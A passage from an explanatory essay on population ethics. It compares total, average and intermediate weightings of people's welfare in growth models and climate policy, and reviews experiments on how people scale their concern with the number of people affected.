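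The exponent also depends on where a model places zero utility. Growth economists often write the utility of consumption as c^(1−s)/(1−s). When s is 3, this equals −1/(2c²), which is negative at every level of consumption. Jones and Schoonbroodt (2007), in *Complements versus Substitutes and Trends in Fertility Choice in Dynastic Models*, show that parents with such a utility function want more children only if total concern falls as the number of children rises. With an exponent of −2, for example, one child at utility −10 contributes −10, and two children at that utility together contribute −2.5, so the parents prefer two.

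The negative numbers come from the formula and don't mean that anyone's life is bad. If they did, this would be a bizarre attitude to children. With s = 3 and an exponent of −2, the number of people cancels out of the family's objective and only its total consumption matters, so children are valuable only for what they produce. Yet models with negative utility fit historical birth rates quite well. Jones and Schoonbroodt's model predicts a fall in American births since 1800 from 36.3 to 17.2 a year per thousand people, about two-thirds of the actual fall. A good fit to birth rates is therefore weak evidence about how much parents care about each child's welfare.

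### Planners who add up other people's concerns

A planner who works for a whole society has to decide whether to add up people's welfare or their objectives, which already include concern for others. In an example from the *primer on caring*, two parents can buy their child a toy that raises the child's welfare by 10 and lowers each parent's by 9. Each parent cares about the child as much as about themselves but not about the other parent, so each counts the purchase as a gain of 1. All three want the toy, although total welfare falls by 8. Adding up their objectives gives a gain of 12, because it counts the child's benefit three times.

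This kind of multiple counting can change how a planner treats population size. Suppose each person has a fixed total of concern T, shared equally among all the others. Each person's welfare then counts once in their own objective and T times in everyone else's combined, so the objectives add up to (1 + T) × total welfare. A planner who sums these objectives is therefore a total utilitarian. If each person instead puts a constant weight w on every other person, the sum is [1 + w(N − 1)] × total welfare, and the planner favours large populations more strongly than a total utilitarian would.

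### Benthamite and Millian planners

Most growth economists give their planner an objective that contains only people's own welfare, and they measure that welfare at each moment instead of over whole lives. Typically, the planner maximises the sum over time of

(discount factor) × N^(1−ε) × (average welfare),

where N is the population alive at that time. Marsiglio, in *Reassessing Edgeworth's Conjecture when Population Dynamics is Stochastic*, describes the two standard versions. The Benthamite criterion, named after Jeremy Bentham, has ε = 0 and weights each generation by its size. The Millian criterion, named after John Stuart Mill, has ε = 1 and ignores size. Values in between give larger generations more weight, but less than in proportion to their numbers.

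The Millian criterion is a discounted sum of averages, not a single average over everyone who ever lives. If a billion people are alive now and two billion will be alive later, a Millian planner gives each later person half the weight of a present person, before any discounting, whereas a single average gives all three billion the same weight. When no policy can change the number of people, the policy that maximises the single average also maximises the total, but a different policy can maximise the Millian sum.

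When population is growing, a lower ε works like a lower discount rate. If the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year and population grows by 2% a year, the weight on average welfare falls by 1% a year under the Benthamite criterion and by 3% under the Millian. The table uses these rates to show the best plan in Marsiglio's model without random shocks, assuming that capital earns 8% a year and that a 1% rise in consumption reduces the value of a further unit by 2%.

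| ε | Weight on average welfare in 50 years, compared with today | Yearly consumption at the start, as a share of capital | Yearly growth in consumption per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Benthamite) | 0.61 | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 (Millian) | 0.22 | 4.5% | 1.5% |

The Benthamite planner asks the present generation to consume less, because more people will benefit later. After about 25 years, consumption per person is higher than under the Millian plan.

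The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested the reverse in 1925, that maximising total welfare would lead to a larger population and a lower standard of living than maximising the average. Later work supports him when resources are fixed, since the planner can then increase the total by dividing the same goods among more people. When the economy can grow, the results conflict. Marsiglio reports two studies in which the Benthamite criterion leads to faster growth and a smaller population, and a third, which models parents' investment in their children's skills, with the opposite result. So a planner who puts more weight on the number of people won't necessarily end up with a larger population or a poorer one.

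Marsiglio also lets population fluctuate at random. If the planner's choices don't affect population growth, the Benthamite criterion still leads to faster economic growth whenever a one per cent rise in consumption makes a further unit worth at least one per cent less, a condition most estimates support. If the fall in value is smaller, Edgeworth can be right, but only if the fluctuations are large enough. With average population growth of 2% a year, their standard deviation would have to exceed 14 percentage points a year, far more than any large country normally experiences. When the planner can influence population growth, the answer also depends on how much each new person reduces the capital available to everyone else.

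### How much does the choice change climate policy?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has said that the choice between total wellbeing, average wellbeing and other aims "will make a great difference to the conclusions we reach". Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017) measured the difference in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, using DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. DICE finds the policy that best balances the cost of cutting emissions now against the damage from warming later. They ran it with a discounted Benthamite objective and a discounted Millian one, for several projections of world population.

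One of their measures is the social cost of carbon, the value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Replacing the United Nations' low population projection with its high one raises the 2025 cost by 85% under the Benthamite criterion, but by only 5% under the Millian one.

Most of the gap comes from how the planners weight a larger generation, as a simple case shows. Suppose each present person can pay to spare each member of a later generation a loss of one unit, everyone is equally rich, and there is no discounting. If the later generation is twice as large, the Benthamite planner will ask each present person to pay up to 2 units, because there are two beneficiaries for every payer. The Millian planner will ask for at most 1 unit, and a planner with ε = 0.5 for at most about 1.4.

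The 85% and the 5% therefore show how much it matters whether a planner weights generations by their size, but they aren't evidence that average utilitarianism, as philosophers usually define it, recommends a low carbon price. DICE takes population as given, so within each projection a planner who maximised a single average over everyone in all generations, with the same discounting, would choose the same carbon price as the Benthamite planner.

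Slower population growth would make climate policy cheaper whether a planner maximizes total welfare (the Benthamite criterion) or average welfare (the Millian one). Scovronick and colleagues estimate that it would soon save billions of dollars a year in the cost of cutting emissions under the Benthamite criterion, while the savings would come much later under the Millian one. But a Benthamite planner also has to count as a loss the good lives that people never born would have had, so whether a smaller population would be better overall depends on the criterion.

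Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, argue that disagreement about the rules may matter less than the Panel suggests. They sketch a case in which total and average welfare both keep rising as the world cuts its carbon emissions to zero. Stopping at a 90% cut would be much worse on the total view and only slightly worse on the average view, but both views recommend eliminating emissions. The case is an illustration, not the output of a climate model, so it shows that the two views can agree but not that they are likely to.

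Their more realistic example is a programme to improve the education and status of young women in poor countries. Suppose that without it, ten billion people would live this century at welfare 5 and 20 billion would live later at welfare 8. With it, some women choose to have fewer children, so nine billion live this century at 6, and reduced climate risk allows 22 billion to live later at 9. Total welfare rises from 210 billion to 252 billion, and average welfare rises from 7 to about 8.1. The average within each period also rises, so we can see that the programme is a good idea without choosing between the rules.

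But the agreement depends on how many people live later. If the smaller generation also had fewer descendants, so that only 15 billion people lived later, the average would still rise but the total would fall to 189 billion. Arrhenius and colleagues assume that the expected number of later lives rises by more than the number of births this century falls, and they acknowledge that social science can't establish the programme's effects with certainty.

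Budolfson and Spears worked on both climate papers, whose findings are compatible because rules that agree on whether to cut emissions can still disagree on how much to pay for each tonne. Arrhenius and colleagues accept that agreement on the best option is not always enough. A politician who has to trade climate policy against health care needs to know how much worse a 95% cut would be than a full one, and the answer depends on the rule. They also mention animals as an exception, because changing conditions may make animal populations grow or shrink while the average animal's welfare stays much the same. Total and average utilitarianism could then lead to very different recommendations.

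A second argument is that policy never involves unlimited numbers of people. A planner could use total welfare for every population size that might matter in practice and leave open how to rank larger ones. The usual proofs that total utilitarianism leads to the Repugnant Conclusion would then not apply, because they assume that populations can be of any size. But the relevant range may be enormous. Suppose it extends to 10^58 lives, one estimate of how many simulated people the universe could support, and an excellent life is 100 times as good as a poor one. Then for almost any population of excellent lives smaller than 10^56, the range contains a population of poor ones with greater total welfare. Arrhenius and colleagues recognise that many people would find this just as repugnant. They also note that the argument does not help someone who leans towards averaging, since it assumes that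 the total is the right measure for populations of realistic size.

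## Whether human concern has a fixed total

Most people feel strongly for one victim they meet and hardly more for millions they never see. Suppose someone would pay $10 to spare a stranger in front of them a week's illness, and $1,000 to spare everybody in the world the same illness. If the $10 is right, sparing all eight billion people is worth $80 billion to them, far more than they have. If the $1,000 is right, sparing the stranger is worth about a hundred-thousandth of a cent. Multiplying the feeling for one person by the number of people leads to a constant weight for each person, while dividing the feeling for humanity among everybody leads to a fixed total.

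They could also keep both amounts, in which case their concern would grow as about the 0.2 power of the number of people helped. But then they would pay $1,010 to spare 101 strangers met one after another, and only $1,000 to spare everyone, including those 101. Multiplying and dividing both remove this inconsistency, so the inconsistency alone gives no reason to prefer either.

### Reasons to multiply

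The online essay *On caring* argues for multiplying our concern for one individual by the number affected. It suggests that our internal "care-o-meter" suits a group of about 150 people but fails for large numbers, so saving one life would feel about as good as saving the world. In its main example, a student called Daniel decides that he would spend three minutes, or $3, on cleaning one oiled seabird. He multiplies this by the many thousands of birds harmed in a recent oil spill and concludes that his concern for them is worth at least $50,000 or two months' hard work.

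This is a good reason not to start from our feeling for humanity. If a million victims and a billion victims produce the same feeling, the feeling can't measure our concern for either, and dividing it by the number of people gives an arbitrary result. But our feeling for one victim could be wrong too, because the sight of a suffering stranger may move us more than we would endorse on reflection. Daniel tries to allow for this by asking what a bird is worth when he isn't looking at it, and his answer is still $3. That answer assumes he has nothing more urgent to pay for. Once he thinks about hunger, disease and war, he concludes that he can't afford even $3 for a bird. Someone who divides their feeling for humanity by the number of people also wouldn't pay to save the bird, but would see no reason to spend the money on a stranger instead.

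Some people defend multiplying concern by the number of people affected by arguing that our feelings developed in small groups, so we should trust them about a few people and use arithmetic for the rest. But the same reasoning would support scaling up responses that we shouldn't. Our taste for sugar also developed in conditions unlike ours, and we shouldn't extend it to everything the shops now sell. Our ancestors probably also felt hostility towards neighbouring tribes, and the argument doesn't explain why we should scale up the compassion but not the hostility.

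A better argument starts from the fact that we usually care more about people as we get to know them. We mostly learn about qualities, such as humour or courage, that they had before we met. So we already had reasons to care and just didn't know about them yet. Presumably we have similar reasons to care about strangers.

As a theory of how emotions work, this is incomplete. Parents love children they have not yet seen, and some couples care less about each other the longer they live together. A defender can reply that the argument is about reasons for concern, not the causes of our feelings. Whatever makes a parent love a child, the parent can recognise that the child's pain would be bad whoever's child it was. If the reasons lie in the person, discovering another billion people elsewhere doesn't change them, which is hard to reconcile with dividing our concern by the number of people. An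 averager could still insist that each person gives us a reason whose strength depends on how many others there are, and facts about friendship don't directly refute this. The argument also concerns people who already exist, so it doesn't show that we have a reason to create more of them.

Another reply is that many people wish they cared more about strangers, while few wish they cared less. This breaks the symmetry for anyone who has the wish. But we all benefit from living among altruists, so people may partly want everyone to become more caring, which is different from wanting to change alone.

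### Dividing 100 moral units

In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (2019), Waytz, Iyer and colleagues measured how people distribute their concern by asking 131 Americans to divide 100 "moral units" among 16 non-overlapping groups, from immediate family through all people and all animals to everything in existence, including rocks. Conservatives gave humans a larger share than liberals did, with a correlation of 0.32. The division participants considered ideal hardly differed from the one they said they made in daily life.

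The limit of 100 forced people to take units from one group to give them to another. Waytz and colleagues therefore repeated the task with 263 other Americans, who could hand out as many units as they liked. The totals ranged from 10 to 10^53. Conservatives still gave humans a larger share, but the correlation fell to 0.14, and political views did not predict the totals. The second group was younger and contained more men, so something other than removing the limit may have weakened the correlation.

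Neither version can show whether concern has a fixed total. The first imposes one, and in the second, people with totals of 10 and 10^53 might have the same attitude, because multiplying every weight by a constant doesn't change how anyone ranks outcomes. A better test would be to add a seventeenth group and see whether people took units away from the other 16. People also assign the units to groups rather than individuals. Ten units for a family of five make two each, whereas ten for a country of 330 million make 0.00000003 each, so someone who gives both groups ten weights individuals very unequally. Waytz and colleagues also described the units as a currency that people can spend on others, and people have limited time and money to spend, however much weight they give to each person.

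### Gifts that reach several people at once

Andreoni (2007), in *Giving gifts to groups*, avoided this last problem by using gifts that cost no more when they helped more people. In his experiment, 120 participants each made 24 decisions about how many tokens to keep and how many to pass to between one and nine others. Every recipient received the full value of each passed token, so a gift to nine people did nine times as much good as the same gift to one. Andreoni paid participants according to one of their decisions, chosen at random.

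He assumed that a giver cares about their own earnings and about n^b times the earnings of each recipient, where n is the number of recipients. The exponent b plays the same role as θ. He estimated b at 0.68 for all participants together, which means that giving two people a dollar each is worth about as much to the giver as giving one person $1.59. His estimate is close to the 0.71 that economists have used for parents' concern for their children. Leaving out 11 people who kept everything, he found an exponent of 0 for 25% of participants, 1 for 17%, and in between for 58%.

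Most participants therefore fit an intermediate rule, but the rule applies to the recipients of a gift, not to the whole population. An average utilitarian who counted everybody in the world would still think that giving nine people a dollar each does nine times as much good as giving one person a dollar, since the population is the same either way. An exponent of 0 means that the giver has a fixed total of concern for the recipients of a particular gift. It could also reflect a sense of fairness. A giver who wants each recipient to end up with as much as the giver keeps will look only at earnings per person, without thinking that anyone matters less in a larger group. Andreoni found five participants who came close to choosing this way.

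### Saving more lives or a larger share of them

People also seem to care about the proportion of victims they can save. Bartels and Burnett (2011), in *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking*, compare a programme that saves 60 of 240 people with one that saves 50 of 100. Constant weight favours saving the 60, as does averaging over everyone alive. Preferring to save the 50 requires giving each person less weight when more people are at risk alongside them. If total concern for a group at risk grows as the group's size to the power θ, saving 50 of 100 is better when θ is below 0.79. A fixed total for each group is the extreme case, where θ is 0.

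In an earlier experiment by Bartels, nearly half the participants preferred saving 225 of 300 people to saving 230 of 920. This does not strongly support separate totals, because the two numbers saved are so close that any exponent below about 0.98 favors saving the 225. Even someone who treats proportions as little more than a tie-breaker would make that choice.

Bartels and Burnett then tested whether people's preference for saving a larger proportion of victims depends on how they picture the victims. Thirty students watched figures representing people or animals at risk appear on a screen. For some students, the figures moved into place separately, and for others they moved together. The students chose between programmes such as one saving 14 of 17 and one saving 15 of 175. On a scale from 0 for the larger number to 1 for the larger proportion, the average was 0.34 when the figures had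 moved separately and 0.56 when they had moved together. In a second experiment, 50 students judged which choice was morally obligatory, with a similar result. The animation had more influence on students who said the issue was close to their core moral values.

The samples are small, but the result makes it hard to treat a preference for proportions as a considered view about how much people count. The same number of lives was at stake in both conditions, and how the figures moved is irrelevant to how much anyone matters.

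### Choosing between populations

None of these experiments lets participants change how many people exist. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked about such changes directly in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 175 people rated whether adding a happy person made a world better or worse, where the world was either empty or had ten billion people with neutral lives. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no better or worse, the average rating was 5.64 for the empty world and 4.74 for the populated one.

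If each person's welfare has constant weight, the two additions are equally good. If total concern is fixed, the second is about a ten-billionth as good as the first. The ratings lie between these, as Hurka's variable-value view would predict. If we treat a rating's distance from 4 as an amount of value, which is a strong assumption for a seven-point scale, the ratings fit a growth exponent of about 0.97. Participants cared somewhat less about adding a person to a crowded world, but the drop was far smaller than averaging requires.

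Another 789 participants chose between two civilisations, one ten times as large as the other, whose members were all equally well off. Caviola and colleagues told them to assume that neither would be overpopulated. Ratings above 4 favour the larger civilisation.

| | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy lives | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
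| Neutral lives | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy lives | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Someone who judged populations by their average welfare would answer 4 every time. A rule with an upper limit on total concern can explain why the preference for more happy people weakens, but not why it reverses at a billion. Some participants said they were still worried about crowding, and the ratings for neutral lives fall in much the same way, although the equal-weight rules give neutral lives no value, however many there are. We can roughly correct for this by subtracting the neutral ratings from the others. The preference for more happy people then shrinks from 0.47 to 0.23 as the populations grow, and the preference for fewer unhappy people shrinks from 1.61 to 1.16. Both changes are consistent with giving each person less weight as the population grows, although unhappiness counts for much more than happiness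 throughout.

A third experiment held total happiness constant. Participants clearly preferred a civilisation of 4,000 people at happiness 60 to one of 6,000 at 40. When the happiness levels were −60 and −40, they preferred the larger civilisation, where each person suffered less. Averaging and every growth exponent below 1 give both of these rankings. Constant weight ranks the two civilisations equally in both cases, and a positive critical level ranks the smaller one higher in both. Only 47% of the 825 participants realised that the totals were equal, but Caviola and colleagues found the same pattern among those who got all the arithmetic right.

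Participants even thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average, which philosophers usually regard as one of the worst implications of averaging. They gave more weight to the total when Caviola and colleagues asked them to think carefully. In an experiment that set higher averages against higher totals, 461 people made five choices about either happy or unhappy civilisations. In all ten comparisons, those asked to reflect gave answers closer to the total view than those asked to follow their first reaction. But increasing the larger civilisation from a million people to a billion, all at happiness 50, hardly changed either group's answers.

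That could mean people put a limit on total concern, or that a million and a billion feel much the same to them. Caviola and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people would pay roughly as much to help 2,000 birds as to help 200,000. No equal-weight rule can justify this, since even someone who averages welfare should value the larger rescue a hundred times as highly. David Reinstein, who summarised two expert reviews of the experiments for The Unjournal, calls the work a strong start but thinks it needs follow-up before we can be reasonably confident about what people in general believe.

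### Deciding whether a second group will exist

*Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics* (Allanson and Robson, 2024) estimated a weighting rule for each of 115 British adults. Participants had a budget to spend on the health of two groups, whose members would all live for 80 years with a quality of life between 0 and 100. In 12 of the 22 rounds, participants also decided whether the second group would exist.

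In one such round, the budget could give two million people a quality of life of 100 or six million people a quality of life of 50. The larger group has more total health but a lower average. With no critical level, creating the larger group is better if the growth exponent is above 0.63. With constant weight, it is better if the critical level is below 25. Participants created the larger group in 769 of 1,380 decisions.

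Allanson and Robson assumed that people maximise N^θ × (average health − c), where N is the number of people, c is a critical level and the average is adjusted for inequality. The model fitted 79 participants well enough to estimate their preferences. Of these, 63% had an exponent of 1, 22% had an exponent of 0 and 15% were in between. The most common combination, at 39%, was constant weight per person (an exponent of 1) with no critical level. The estimates also imply that 53% would reject a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, no matter how many people with a quality of life of 1 it included.

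According to the estimates, about 34% of participants had a positive critical level that could affect their choices. Another 20% or so had a positive critical level that made no difference, because they were averagers. Their exponent is 0, so the formula subtracts the same c from every average, which can't change any ranking. Some of the 34% may have been averagers as well. If they had the rest of the world's population in mind, Tarsney and Thomas's theorem implies that averaging would lead them to choose much as a critical-level rule does. Twelve decisions per person are too few to separate these possibilities.

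Far more people had an exponent of 1 here than in Andreoni's experiment, where 17% did. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the gap may be because Andreoni's participants gave away their own money, while Allanson and Robson's spent a public budget. This would fit Ng's suggestion to let the weight shrink only where our own interests are at stake.

### Limited attention and limited weight

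Even if better studies found that most people had an exponent of 0.68, it wouldn't follow that 0.68 was the right one. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey of public attitudes to rationing intensive care for newborn babies, argues that its findings can't establish a moral conclusion by deduction, but can contribute to reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and our judgements about cases until they fit together. Respondents were strikingly utilitarian, unlike those in several earlier surveys of the public. The paper suggests that this may be because they were choosing between two individual patients instead of dividing funds between groups.

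In reflective equilibrium, a judgement should count for more if it survives careful thought and a change of wording. The preference for proportions does badly on this test, since an animation can shift it. The preference for a higher average does better. It persists among people who understand the arithmetic but weakens when they reflect, so it is only weak evidence against constant weight.

Limits on sympathy are even weaker evidence for a fixed total. Suppose a doctor has ten hours a day for patients. With 50 patients, each gets 12 minutes, and with 100, each gets six. That gives the doctor no reason to think that each patient's health matters half as much. Now suppose a single water filter could protect every patient from the same infection, at the same cost however many there were. The filter is worth twice as much with 100 patients as with 50 if the doctor gives each patient a constant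 weight, but it is worth the same if the patients share a fixed total. Neither the length of the doctor's day nor the number of patients the doctor can feel sorry for supports the second answer. A defender of the fixed total needs a different kind of argument, such as Harsanyi's lottery.
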